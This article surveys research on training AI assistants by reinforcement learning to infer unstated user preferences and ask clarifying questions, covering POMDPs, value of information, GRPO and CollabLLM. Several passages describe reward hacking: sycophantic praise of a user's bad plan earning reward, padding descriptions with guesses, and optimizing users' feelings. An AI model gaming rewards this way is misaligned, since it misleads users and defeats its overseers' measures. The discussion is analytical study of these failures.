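# Training AI assistants by reinforcement learning to infer what users want

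## What the assistant must infer, and how reinforcement learning rewards it

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks as well. Users rarely write down everything that matters to them, because some of it seems obvious, some hasn't occurred to them yet, and some would take longer to explain than the task is worth. Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program tries things, receives a numerical score for what happened, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. Roughly, an assistant is trained this way by having a model hold whole conversations with users (usually simulated ones), rating each conversation by its result, and strengthening the behaviour that led to good results. If the result depends on something the user left out, a model that finds it out should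 score better.

The opening example in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) is a user's question about a table: "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (A carryforward is a past loss that a company may set against later profits for tax.) The table has one figure for 2018 and another for 2019, and the assistant doesn't know which year the user means. In the paper's illustration, a standard model answers at once and gives a wrong answer that combines the two figures. The year is a hidden preference, meaning something the user wants that affects which result is best and that nobody has told the assistant.

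When a request leaves out many details, the assistant has to judge which one is most worth asking about before it knows any of them. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating, what wood the table is made of, or about many other details. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food, but the user has not mentioned the catalogue.

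### The task as a POMDP

Researchers usually formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of making decisions in sequence when part of the situation is hidden from the decision-maker. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the state consists of the conversation so far, which the assistant can read, and the user's type, *u*, which it cannot. The type covers everything about the user that affects which result is best, such as the year they have in mind, how they like to learn, or an old injury that rules out certain exercises. The assistant's action is its next message. The user's reply continues the conversation and also gives evidence about *u*, because different types of user would reply differently. The reward depends on *u* too, so the same answer can earn full reward with one user and none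 with another.

Since the assistant cannot see *u*, the best it can have is a belief, which here means a probability for each type the user might be. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a reply:

new belief in *u* ∝ (probability that a user of type *u* would reply this way) × (old belief in *u*)

The sign ∝ means that the results must still be rescaled to add up to one. Suppose the assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 that the user wants the 2019 figure and 0.4 that they want the 2018 figure. The user then mentions checking an old filing. Someone who wants the 2018 figure would say this with probability 0.8, and someone who wants the 2019 figure would say it with probability 0.2. The products are 0.12 for 2019 and 0.32 for 2018, which rescale to about 0.27 and 0.73, so the assistant's best guess changes from 2019 to 2018 even though the remark names no year. The assistant then values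 a possible answer by averaging the reward it would earn with each type of user, weighted by these probabilities.

Wan and colleagues assume that the user's type stays fixed throughout the conversation, and so does *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a model to question users before a long research task begins. But people change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a POMDP in which the hidden intent can shift from one turn to the next (a turn is one user message and the assistant's response to it), for instance when the user revises a constraint or switches to a different task. Early evidence then becomes outdated, and an assistant that settled on the user's intent in the first exchange will act on something the user no longer wants.

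The other simplification is the explicit belief, since hardly any trained assistant keeps a list of user types with probabilities. Li and colleagues state that their policy works directly from the visible history. A policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives the probability of each response to a conversation so far. Whatever serves as a belief is inside the network, and training has to put it there. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, a system called REVOIR that was built without any training. A language model writes out several hypotheses about what the user wants, a scoring step weights each by how well it fits the conversation, and the system simulates the answers that each hypothetical user would give. For most assistants in this field, Bayes' rule is better read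 as a standard of good inference than as a description of what the model computes.

### What a question is worth

An assistant that could ask everything would be accurate and unbearable. It needs some way of telling a good question from a waste of the user's time, and decision theory has had one for decades, the value of information. Pranav M R and colleagues write it as a difference:

value of a question = E[best expected result once the answer is in] − best expected result now

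The E stands for an average over the answers the user might give. The assistant does not know which answer the user will give, but it can work out what it would do after each.

Suppose the user wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 for delivering the right one and 0 for the wrong one. If it guesses A, its expected reward is 0.6. If it asks and the user answers truthfully, its reward is 1, so asking raises the expected reward by 0.4. Subtracting a penalty of 0.1 for taking the user's time leaves 0.9, which is still better than guessing. With that penalty, the assistant should ask whenever its better guess has less than a 0.9 chance of being right. Asking is still better in this example if the user's answers are correct only 80% of the time, because the expected reward is then 0.8 before the penalty and 0.7 after it.

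A question can therefore resolve a lot of uncertainty without being useful. If the user doesn't care about the wood, learning that the table is oak doesn't improve the picture. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize the common alternative of picking the question with the highest expected information gain, because this favors the question that most reduces uncertainty about the user, regardless of whether the information is useful. REVOIR asks only when the value of asking, after subtracting the burden of asking, exceeds the value of acting. On ADAPT, a benchmark of household planning for simulated users with particular preferences, REVOIR reached preference satisfaction rates of 56 to 59%, against 44% for a model fine-tuned on ADAPT to ask clarifying questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

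The calculation also changes if the user can correct a mistake. If the assistant in the example of A and B tries A without asking, it is right six times in ten. The other four times, the user corrects it, which takes 0.1 off the score, and the assistant produces B. The average score is 0.96, better than the 0.9 from asking first. This assumes that a wrong attempt does no harm beyond the correction. If the attempt deletes files or sends an email, and the damage exceeds 0.15, asking first is better again. REVOIR accounts for this. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct its answers in a question-answering test, it often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models adapted badly, and they generally asked less as the researchers raised their reasoning effort.

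Accuracy is a poor measure of skill at clarifying because it ignores the length of the exchange. On the benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), which penalizes models for longer exchanges, Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout usually inferred the right intent but earned a lower reward because it took too long.

These ideas predate language models. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the estimate was below a lower threshold, went ahead if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it fell in between. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, modeled questioning users as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with a hidden utility function, a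 penalty for each question and a decision at the end. Boutilier also pointed out that valuing questions one at a time can underestimate their worth. If no single answer would change the decision, every question looks worthless, even when two of them together would be worth asking.

### Why rating one reply at a time favours guessing

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and training pushes the assistant towards responses that the reward model scores highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that, in the standard setup, annotators read the conversation so far and rank candidates for the next message without seeing what that message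 leads to.

Suppose ten such annotators grade replies to the A-or-B request, and six of them have A in mind. If the score measures whether the reply delivers what the user wanted, a confident answer of A gets 0.6, while "Do you mean A or B?" gets 0 because it doesn't contain an answer. If the annotators score the conversation after one more exchange, the guess still gets 0.6 but the question gets 0.9. Even careful annotators can favor the guess when they grade the exchange halfway through.

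Zhang and colleagues address this by grading the assistant's first message after the conversation has continued. They simulate users who interpret a question differently, let each one answer the assistant's clarifying question, and prefer whichever first message, a clarifying question or a direct answer, leads to the right final answer for the most users. They break ties in favor of the direct answer to discourage needless questions. Models trained on these preference labels scored 4 to 5% higher on F1, which measures the overlap between the given and expected answers, than models trained on standard labels.

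Zhang and colleagues speculate that assistants are reluctant to ask questions because annotators mark questions down. Their experiment is evidence that their remedy works, which is weaker support for the explanation itself. Li and colleagues' results suggest that there is also another cause. They first fine-tuned models to imitate example conversations that contained clarifying questions. No annotator had marked questions down in that data, yet the resulting models never asked one, whether the request was ambiguous or clear. After reinforcement learning, their larger model asked clarifying questions in response to about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. However, the reward didn't depend only on the final answer. It also included a bonus for asking when the dataset labelled a request ambiguous and a penalty for failing to. When Li and colleagues removed this part, the model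 asked about far fewer of the ambiguous requests. Scoring the final result stops questions from being marked down, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to ask them.

Clarifying questions are the clearest case of a wider mismatch. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) observe in *COLLABLLM* that an assistant can score highly on every reply without producing a good final result. For example, it can draft an appealing introduction and conclusion for an article that is incoherent as a whole.

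### Learning from the outcome

The alternative is to score the trajectory, the full record of an interaction: the user's messages, the assistant's messages, and any tool calls and their results. An outcome reward scores the result of the whole interaction, while a process reward scores a turn along the way. Holding millions of conversations with real people would be slow and expensive, so most researchers use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user.

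The score can reflect a user's hidden preference only if the scorer has access to it. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), the simulator has a description of what the user wants, and so do the LLM judges, the language models that score the finished conversation. The assistant sees only the conversation, so it can raise its score only by guessing well or by drawing the information out. It learns what works on the simulated users it trains with. If they always answer questions patiently and precisely, the policy will suit people who do the same.

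The learning itself usually relies on a policy gradient. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reduces it to a product of two things:

change to the model ∝ (how good the result was) × (the direction that makes this action more likely)

A positive score makes the assistant's messages in that conversation more likely, and a negative score makes them less likely. The user's messages affect the score, but the update does not change their probabilities. The probability of the whole conversation is the product of the probabilities of the assistant's messages and the user's messages. Only the assistant's probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so the user's terms drop out of the gradient of the log probability.

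Raw scores make a poor signal. If every conversation scored somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the update would strengthen all of them, the mediocre along with the good. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a trajectory did than the average of comparable ones. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, gets that average in a simple way. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model makes several attempts at the same starting request, and each attempt's advantage is

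(its score − the group's mean score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Let the model try the tax question four times with a simulated user who wants the 2018 figure. In the first conversation it asks which year and answers correctly. In the second it guesses 2018. In the third it guesses 2019. In the fourth it asks whether the user would like the figure in thousands, and then guesses 2019. The scores are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every word the assistant produced in a conversation gets that conversation's number. (Two further terms limit how far a single update can move the model and how far the model can drift from a reference copy of itself.)

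In this group, the lucky guess in the second conversation earns the same credit as the useful question in the first. The difference shows up only over many groups, because another user may want 2019, and guessing will fail some users whom a question would have helped. The learning signal is therefore right on average but noisy in each case. Working out which turns in a trajectory deserve the credit or blame is called credit assignment, and several of the newer methods are designed to do this. Others add small rewards during the conversation for learning about the user, which is a form of reward shaping.

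If all four conversations score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO can also strengthen a good question only if one of the attempts contains it, which is an obstacle when the starting model never asks questions. In DeepSeekMath, reinforcement learning made the model's majority answer right more often but did not raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right, which suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, according to the textbook. With scores of 1, 0, 0, 0, for example, the single success gets an advantage of about 1.7. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but the model then learns less from hard requests with a rare success.

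Some projects skip the scoring-and-sampling loop and train models on recorded judgments instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, uses pairs of responses and adjusts the model directly to favour the preferred response in each pair, without a separate reward model. *KTO* (2024) doesn't need pairs, only a label marking each response as desirable or undesirable, which is closer to what a thumbs-up button provides.

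### Four things a reward can track

All of these methods increase whatever the score measures, and so far "a good result" has meant a number that someone supplies. In practice, it can mean at least four different things. Suppose the user with the tax question says "just the number, please", gets the 2018 figure, clicks the thumbs-up and copies the figure into a tax return, but the company is no longer allowed to claim that loss on the return.

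The conversation went perfectly by the standard of task success, because the figure matches the reference answer. Li and colleagues check roughly this. Pranav M R and colleagues similarly score the share of a request's missing details that the assistant recovers. Such rewards are hard to dispute where a reference exists, but they don't measure anything the reference leaves out.

The assistant also respected the user's stated preference for a number without commentary. RLHF relies on statements and choices like this, which are less reliable than they look. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often form a judgment on the spot, from cues in the question, without holding a settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for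 18.6% of prompts. So a reward model can fit its data well and still have partly learned incidental effects of how the questions were asked.

The thumbs-up stands for measured satisfaction, meaning any recorded sign that the user liked a response, such as a rating, a reaction or continued use. It is easy to collect, comes from real people, and is available for tasks that have no reference answer. Simulated training often uses a substitute. In COLLABLLM, for example, part of the reward is a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

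The conversation did not serve the user's interests, meaning what would be best for the user on an informed view of the consequences. A warning about the tax return would have done so, even though the user had asked for no commentary and might have found it irritating. Interests are the hardest of the four to score because the consequences come after the conversation ends and often nobody records them. In the framework of assistance games, the assistant aims to maximize the user's true reward but starts out uncertain what it is. Training still requires a numerical reward from some source.

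The gap between the reward and the target allows reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. When the reward is measured satisfaction, an obvious form is sycophancy, where the assistant tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose two of four conversations earn a thumbs-up, one because it solved the user's problem and the other because it praised the user's bad plan. GRPO gives both of these conversations an advantage of +1.

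## CollabLLM: scoring a reply by the simulated conversation that follows

When a single score covers a whole conversation, a lucky guess gets the same score as a useful question. CollabLLM (Wu et al., 2025) scores each reply separately by simulating the conversation that follows it. The model generates several replies at the same point in a conversation, and a simulated user continues from each one. Training makes the model more likely to give replies whose simulated conversations go well. The work came from Stanford, Microsoft and Georgia Tech, and it won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

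### The multiturn-aware reward

Suppose a user has asked for a blog post and the model has written two candidate replies. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It answers the first candidate, the assistant responds, and they go round once more. Those two turns make one simulated future. The same reply can lead to different conversations, so Wu and colleagues generate three futures for each candidate. They score each conversation as a whole, including everything that came before the reply, and average the three scores. This average estimates what they call the multiturn-aware reward (MR):

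MR(reply) = E[R(conversation so far + reply + future)]

Here the average is over possible futures, and R, the score for a whole conversation, has three parts:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success is measured by comparing the final product of the conversation, such as an article or a piece of code, with a reference. The middle term is a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Interactivity is an LLM judge's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the assistant engages with the user.

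The constant λ is the penalty per token. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and mathematics, so 2,000 tokens incur a penalty of 0.2 for documents and 1 for code or maths. The penalty is capped at 1, so a code or maths conversation can grow beyond 2,000 tokens without being penalised further. In the maths evaluation, the untrained model's own messages already exceeded this length, averaging 3,400 tokens per conversation.

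All the candidate replies share the same history, so their scores can differ only because of the replies themselves or chance in the simulated conversations that follow. Simulating three conversations per reply doesn't remove much of that chance. In the training data for documents, the preferred replies averaged 0.312 and the rejected ones 0.246, close enough that chance probably decided some of the rankings. The score also depends on how well the assistant continues the conversation, so a well-chosen question can score poorly if the assistant makes poor use of the answer.

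To build that data, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, play the assistant in 500 conversations for each task. At every turn they ranked its replies by MR and continued the conversation from the best one. They then trained four versions of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter open model from Meta. One was trained to imitate the top-ranked replies (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and another was trained with DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-ranked replies. The other two started from these two and were trained further on replies they generated themselves, using either DPO again or proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which Wu co-wrote for an open-source training library, adapts the method to GRPO.

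### Two replies and six futures

Here is how the sum might go for the blog post, with invented numbers and the λ for documents. One candidate reply is an immediate draft, and the other asks whether the post should sound personal or formal.

| Reply and simulated future | Task success | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft; the user dislikes the tone and gets a rewrite | 0.36 | 2,400 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
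| Draft; two rewrites, neither quite right | 0.30 | 2,800 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Draft; the tone happens to suit | 0.40 | 1,600 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Question; the user gives a clear answer | 0.40 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| Question; the user gives a brief answer | 0.38 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Question; the user doesn't know, and the draft misses | 0.30 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 0.30 |

The draft averages about 0.33 and the question about 0.57, so training favours the question. With only one future for each reply, the draft could have scored higher, because its best future scores above the question's worst.

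Most of the gap comes from the interactivity marks, the last part of the reward. Without them, the averages are about 0.13 and 0.17, so asking the question still scores higher, but by 0.04 instead of 0.24.

Wu and colleagues give an example from their coding task. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library. The untrained model immediately writes one that also converts everything to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The simulated user objects, but the final code is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks which tokenizer the user wants and how to handle errors, and its final code passes every test. An LLM judge that scored the two opening replies for helpfulness rated the untrained model's reply higher because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on task success alone, since the untrained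 model's code was wrong and CollabLLM's questions contained no solution. CollabLLM's reply scored far higher only when the score included the next two or three turns.

### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues tested the models on three tasks, again using GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user. In the first, the assistant helps write a document, which is compared with one of 100 Medium articles using BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words the two texts share. The second uses 600 coding problems and measures how often the final code passes its tests. The third uses 200 problems from the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated interactivity. Wu and colleagues compared the trained models with the Llama model before this training, both with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions and be proactive.

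| Model | Document BLEU | Code pass rate (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Interactivity (document / code / maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 | 46 / 22 / 44 |
| Llama with proactive prompt | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 62 / 34 / 46 |
| CollabLLM, PPO | 38.5 | 14.0 | 13.0 | 78 / 41 / 52 |
| CollabLLM, online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 92 / 52 / 60 |

The online DPO version of CollabLLM improved task performance over the best baseline by an average of 18.5%, with relative gains of 5% on documents, 18% on code and 32% on maths. In maths, it solved 33 of 200 problems (16.5%), compared with 25 (12.5%) for the baseline. It still failed about five in six maths problems and a larger share of the coding problems. It wrote about 13% fewer tokens than the best baseline.

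The low scores partly reflect the base model. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, reproduced the offline DPO version with Gemma-3-4B, a newer Google model half the size of Llama-3.1-8B. On their version of the maths task, Gemma scored 82.3% both before and after CollabLLM training. Its BLEU score rose only from 32.2 to 33.1, a change smaller than the untrained model's variation between runs. On Llama, Wu and colleagues' offline version had gained 4.5 points in maths and 4.2 BLEU points. Gemma still had room to improve, since Wang and colleagues raised its maths score to 91.5% by training it on its own full conversations with a simulator they had tuned to be less agreeable. They blame the offline version's fixed data, because a model that learns from recorded conversations isn't trained on what follows its own replies. That criticism doesn't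 apply to the two online versions of CollabLLM, which they did not reproduce.

### Does looking ahead help?

A model could improve under this training merely because the reward includes interactivity and brevity, not because of the simulated futures. Wu and colleagues checked this on the document task. They trained one model with the full three-part reward applied to the reply alone, and others with a look-ahead of one, two or three turns. They also tried rewarding only immediate task success, or using an immediate helpfulness rating. The look-ahead versions did better on BLEU, length and interactivity than the versions with immediate rewards, and a longer window generally helped. Wu and colleagues settled on two turns to limit computation, since three futures of two turns each already require generating up to twelve more messages for every candidate reply.

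This is the best evidence in the paper for the central idea, because the comparison keeps the parts of the reward the same and changes only when the scoring happens. It covers one task, though, and the one with the crudest measure of success. Two turns are also a short horizon for a long piece of work. If a question about the structure of a report pays off only in the fifth exchange, the assistant gets no credit for the benefit. (Other researchers give individual turns a reward without simulating futures at all, as in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026).)

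The model's training carried over to a different kind of task. Wu and colleagues took the version trained on coding and asked it questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for Llama without this training. It also asked for clarification on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%. The reward does little to discourage these unnecessary requests, since a short question adds very few tokens.

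### The study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the original Llama, Llama with the proactive prompt, or CollabLLM. They rated the exchange every three turns, and at the end they rated the document and the whole interaction from 1 to 10.

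The claim that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% comes from this study. The figure matches the gap between the 56.9% of CollabLLM's users who rated their document "very good" (9 or 10) and the 39.3% of the untrained model's users who did. So it is a difference of 17.6 percentage points in top ratings, and average satisfaction rose by much less. In a post for Microsoft Research, Wu and colleagues report that CollabLLM beat the best baseline by 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 for the interaction, on the ten-point scale. With 60 or 70 people per assistant, even the gap in top ratings is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

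Users spent 10.4% less time with CollabLLM than with untrained Llama, and 15.6% less than with the proactive prompt, which users complained kept asking the same questions. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could not show whether an assistant could have finished the job in fewer.

Some details of the design probably helped an assistant that asks questions. Participants made notes about their topic before they started, and Wu and colleagues told them to share these gradually. People may well behave that way, but the instruction also guaranteed that the assistant had something to ask about and that the user had an answer ready. The rating scale also listed useful follow-up questions as one sign of a "good" assistant. Participants rated the documents they had just written, and nobody else judged the documents' quality. The ratings do measure real users' satisfaction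 at the end of a real piece of work, which is more than most studies in this field have.

The comments are more informative than the averages. One participant said the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". One user of CollabLLM liked that the model made them think of new things, while another complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### What the reward pays for

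Interactivity is both part of the reward and one of the measures of success, so the 46.3% average increase that Wu and colleagues report shows that training increased something it was designed to increase. The average is slightly inflated because the maths figure uses the weaker of the two baselines. Under the evaluation instructions, the judge must give the top mark to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" and ignore whether the answers are correct, so an assistant can score well on interactivity while getting the problem wrong.

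This matters more because the three parts of the reward, though equally weighted, vary by such different amounts. On the document task, the online DPO version of Llama scored 0.046 higher than untrained Llama on BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, and 0.46 higher on interactivity. Its shorter conversations reduced the token penalty by about 0.049. If the training judge scored interactivity roughly as the evaluation judge did, more than four-fifths of the improvement in reward came from interactivity.

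*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interactivity and usefulness go together. Its simulated users don't fully know what they want. A user might begin by wanting a story with an animal in it, and discover only on reading a draft about a dog that it should be a pet. Users can't ask for what they haven't discovered, and an open question such as "What type of pet?" doesn't help them discover it, but a concrete suggestion or a draft can. With these users, CollabLLM was worse than untrained Llama at bringing out what they wanted in all three tasks, scoring 37.3 against 38.2 in creative writing and 45.8 against 49.1 in technical writing, for example. Yet it scored higher than Llama for interactivity in all three. Similarly, one of the paper's own models scored 92 for interactivity in creative writing but uncovered fewer of the users' preferences than a related model that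 scored 33.

Kim and colleagues designed their simulator so that open questions would be ineffective, which partly explains CollabLLM's poor result there. CollabLLM's own simulator makes the opposite assumption. Its prompt gives the simulated user the complete goal document, along with instructions to be vague at first, make occasional mistakes and save effort. This user always has an answer that a question can draw out. CollabLLM therefore learns to uncover preferences that are already fully formed, but gets no practice with people who are still making up their minds.

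Using a reference article narrows the measure further. Two good posts on the same subject may share few phrases, and a writer would be happy with either, but BLEU rewards similarity to the one that happened to appear on Medium. An advantage of BLEU is that an assistant can't raise its score by praising the user, because the reference text is fixed. However, if the simulated user helps the assistant write something better than the reference, the score goes down.

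Developers can replace any of these parts. verl's default settings give accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and subtract 0.0001 per token, but users can change the weights or add measures. *CollabSciReM* (2026) adds scientific rigour to the reward for conversations about scientific research, arguing that a general collaborative reward favours conciseness too strongly there. Domain experts found more novelty and fewer fabrications in the results, but the general reward still did better on some benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' evaluation counts only the assistant's tokens, so a question can appear efficient even if the user has to type a long answer. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), which trains on CollabLLM's coding and document tasks, also counts the user's messages and their length.

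Wu and colleagues describe how they protected study participants' privacy and promise a thorough safety assessment before releasing the trained models. They report no tests for sycophancy or for how the assistant handles harmful requests. Kim and colleagues warn that a model trained to explore vague requests might help a user develop a harmful one. They ran a small check on their own models and found no significant decline in safety scores.

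The choice of what to score matters especially because the method optimizes for effects on the other person's later behaviour. On their project page, Wu and colleagues explain the method with a scene from the sitcom *Friends*, in which Rachel asks Joey where he grew up and he opens up to her. They suggest that success could be measured by whether Joey becomes more romantically engaged. An assistant trained on that score would learn to do whatever reliably changed the user's feelings, and there would be no reference answer to check its replies against.

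## Learning to ask by recovering details withheld from a request

Much of CollabLLM's gain in reward probably came from a judge's impression of how engaging the assistant was. Pranav M R and colleagues use a narrower measure. They remove some details from a full description of a photograph and have a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant sees only the request and questions a simulated user about it. Its reward is the share of the missing details it recovers. Because the researchers removed the details themselves, they know exactly what the hidden preferences are.

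### From a photograph to an incomplete request

The photographs come from DOCCI, a dataset of pictures with long, detailed descriptions written by people. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, splits each description into single facts and writes a yes-or-no check for each. It also gives each fact a weight from 0 to 1 based on how much the picture would change if the fact were different. Pranav M R and colleagues kept the 479 descriptions with at least 20 facts. For each description, they drew a random number from 1 to 15 and hid that many facts, favouring those with higher weights.

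One test request is for a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a tall dark pole, with two birds on a light pole in the corner. It leaves out eight facts, including that the sign shows a black horse and buggy (weight 0.9), that the sky is blue (0.7) and that the birds are sitting apart (0.6).

After its questions, the assistant writes a description for an image generator. A judge, also Flash-Lite, runs the checks for the hidden facts against this text, which gives the recovered utility:

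recovered utility = (total weight of the hidden details in the description) ÷ (total weight of all the hidden details)

The eight weights for the caution sign add up to 5.4. If the description includes the horse and buggy, the direction they face (0.7) and the blue sky, but none of the other hidden facts, it scores 2.3 ÷ 5.4, or about 0.43. With equal weights it scores 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. Pranav M R and colleagues trained with equal weights. The choice seems to matter little, since their 15 test conditions ranked in the same order either way.

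Flash-Lite also plays the user. It gets the full description and strict instructions to reveal one detail at a time and only when asked, deflect questions that are too open, and say it has no preference on points the description doesn't cover.

The assistant is Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Each training step uses eight requests, with 32 conversations about each. In every conversation, the assistant may ask up to as many questions as there are hidden details. Training uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so a conversation's advantage is its score minus the average score of the 32 conversations about the same request.

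Suppose there are only four conversations about the caution sign, and they recover 6, 4, 4 and 2 of the eight details. The scores are 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so the advantages are +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25. Now suppose the model always includes a blue sky when nobody has mentioned the sky. That guess adds an eighth to every score and to the average, so the advantages don't change. Subtracting the average removes the credit for details the model would have guessed anyway. Most of what remains depends on the questions, with some luck in how the simulated user answers them.

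Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with patient users, who answer every question, and another with impatient users, who may stop early. They draw an impatient user's limit from this rule:

probability that the user answers at most *b* questions = (*b* ÷ *B*)^1.5

*B* is the number of questions the assistant may ask. If it may ask eight, the user has a 35% chance of answering four or fewer and an 18% chance of answering all eight. On average the user answers about two-thirds. All 32 conversations in a group share the same limit, so none scores well just because its user stayed longer. The assistant doesn't know the limit, and the researchers expected this to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first.

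### Better questions, not better guesses

The table gives the average share of hidden details that each model recovered on 78 new photographs.

| Test condition | Untrained (%) | Trained with patient users (%) | Trained with impatient users (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 15 | 14 | 18 |
| Set number of questions, patient user | 28 | 78 | 76 |
| Set number of questions, impatient user | 28 | 69 | 66 |
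| Free to stop, patient user | 12 | 70 | 63 |
| Free to stop, impatient user | 13 | 62 | 58 |

In tests with patient users and a set number of questions, training with patient users raised recovery of the withheld details from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the models had to write the description without asking anything, recovery fell slightly, from 14.8% to 13.6%, so the improvement came from the conversation. The untrained model had the same number of questions, but recovered only 13 percentage points more by asking them than by guessing.

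*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a shopping task, where the assistant questions a simulated customer and then tries to pick the right product from 15. Human assistants picked correctly 48% of the time, against 36.9% for the best model. When the researchers gave the models the human assistants' conversations to read, the median model's accuracy rose from about 25% to 49.5%. The models could infer what the customer wanted from a good conversation, but they rarely asked the questions needed to produce one. The human comparison used only 50 sessions and five products.

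Pranav M R and colleagues had a judge check the simulated user's answers to the patient-trained Qwen3-8B. Only 1% of the hidden details in those answers were ones the model hadn't asked about, which suggests that it got its score by asking. Questions about the particular fact drew out 18% of the details, and questions that named only a topic drew out 81%. The instructions allowed the simulated user to reveal only one hidden detail per answer, but 31% of answers revealed two or more. Training limited the number of questions but not their length, so it rewarded questions that drew out more at once. The trained models' questions were 22 to 37 words longer than the untrained model's. The check didn't cover the untrained model, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from broader questions.

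Training with impatient users did not help, even in tests with impatient users, where the model trained that way recovered 65.9% of the hidden details and the patient-trained model recovered 69.1%. One possible reason is that the reward weights every detail equally, so a model gains little by asking about the important ones first. The impatient-trained model also wrote final descriptions about 130 words longer than the untrained model's. The reward counts the hidden details in a description and does not penalize wrong ones, so it makes sense to fill the text with guesses when users leave early. The impatient-trained model's descriptions and pictures showed smaller gains in similarity to the originals than the patient-trained model's did.

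### When to stop asking

In some tests the assistant could choose when to stop asking questions, up to a limit of two per hidden detail. Both trained models stopped too soon. With patient users, the patient-trained model asked about 1.9 questions fewer than there were hidden details, and the impatient-trained one 4.8 fewer. Recovery fell by 7 to 13 points across the four comparisons. This is not very surprising, because every training conversation ran until the questions or the user's patience ran out, so the assistant never had to decide when to stop.

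*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) required models to ask a set number of questions before answering logic problems with missing information. The researchers rejected any earlier answer and told the model to ask again, without telling it what to ask. They interpret the resulting gains as evidence of a latent ability that correction can bring out, but not as evidence that models can tell when they know enough.

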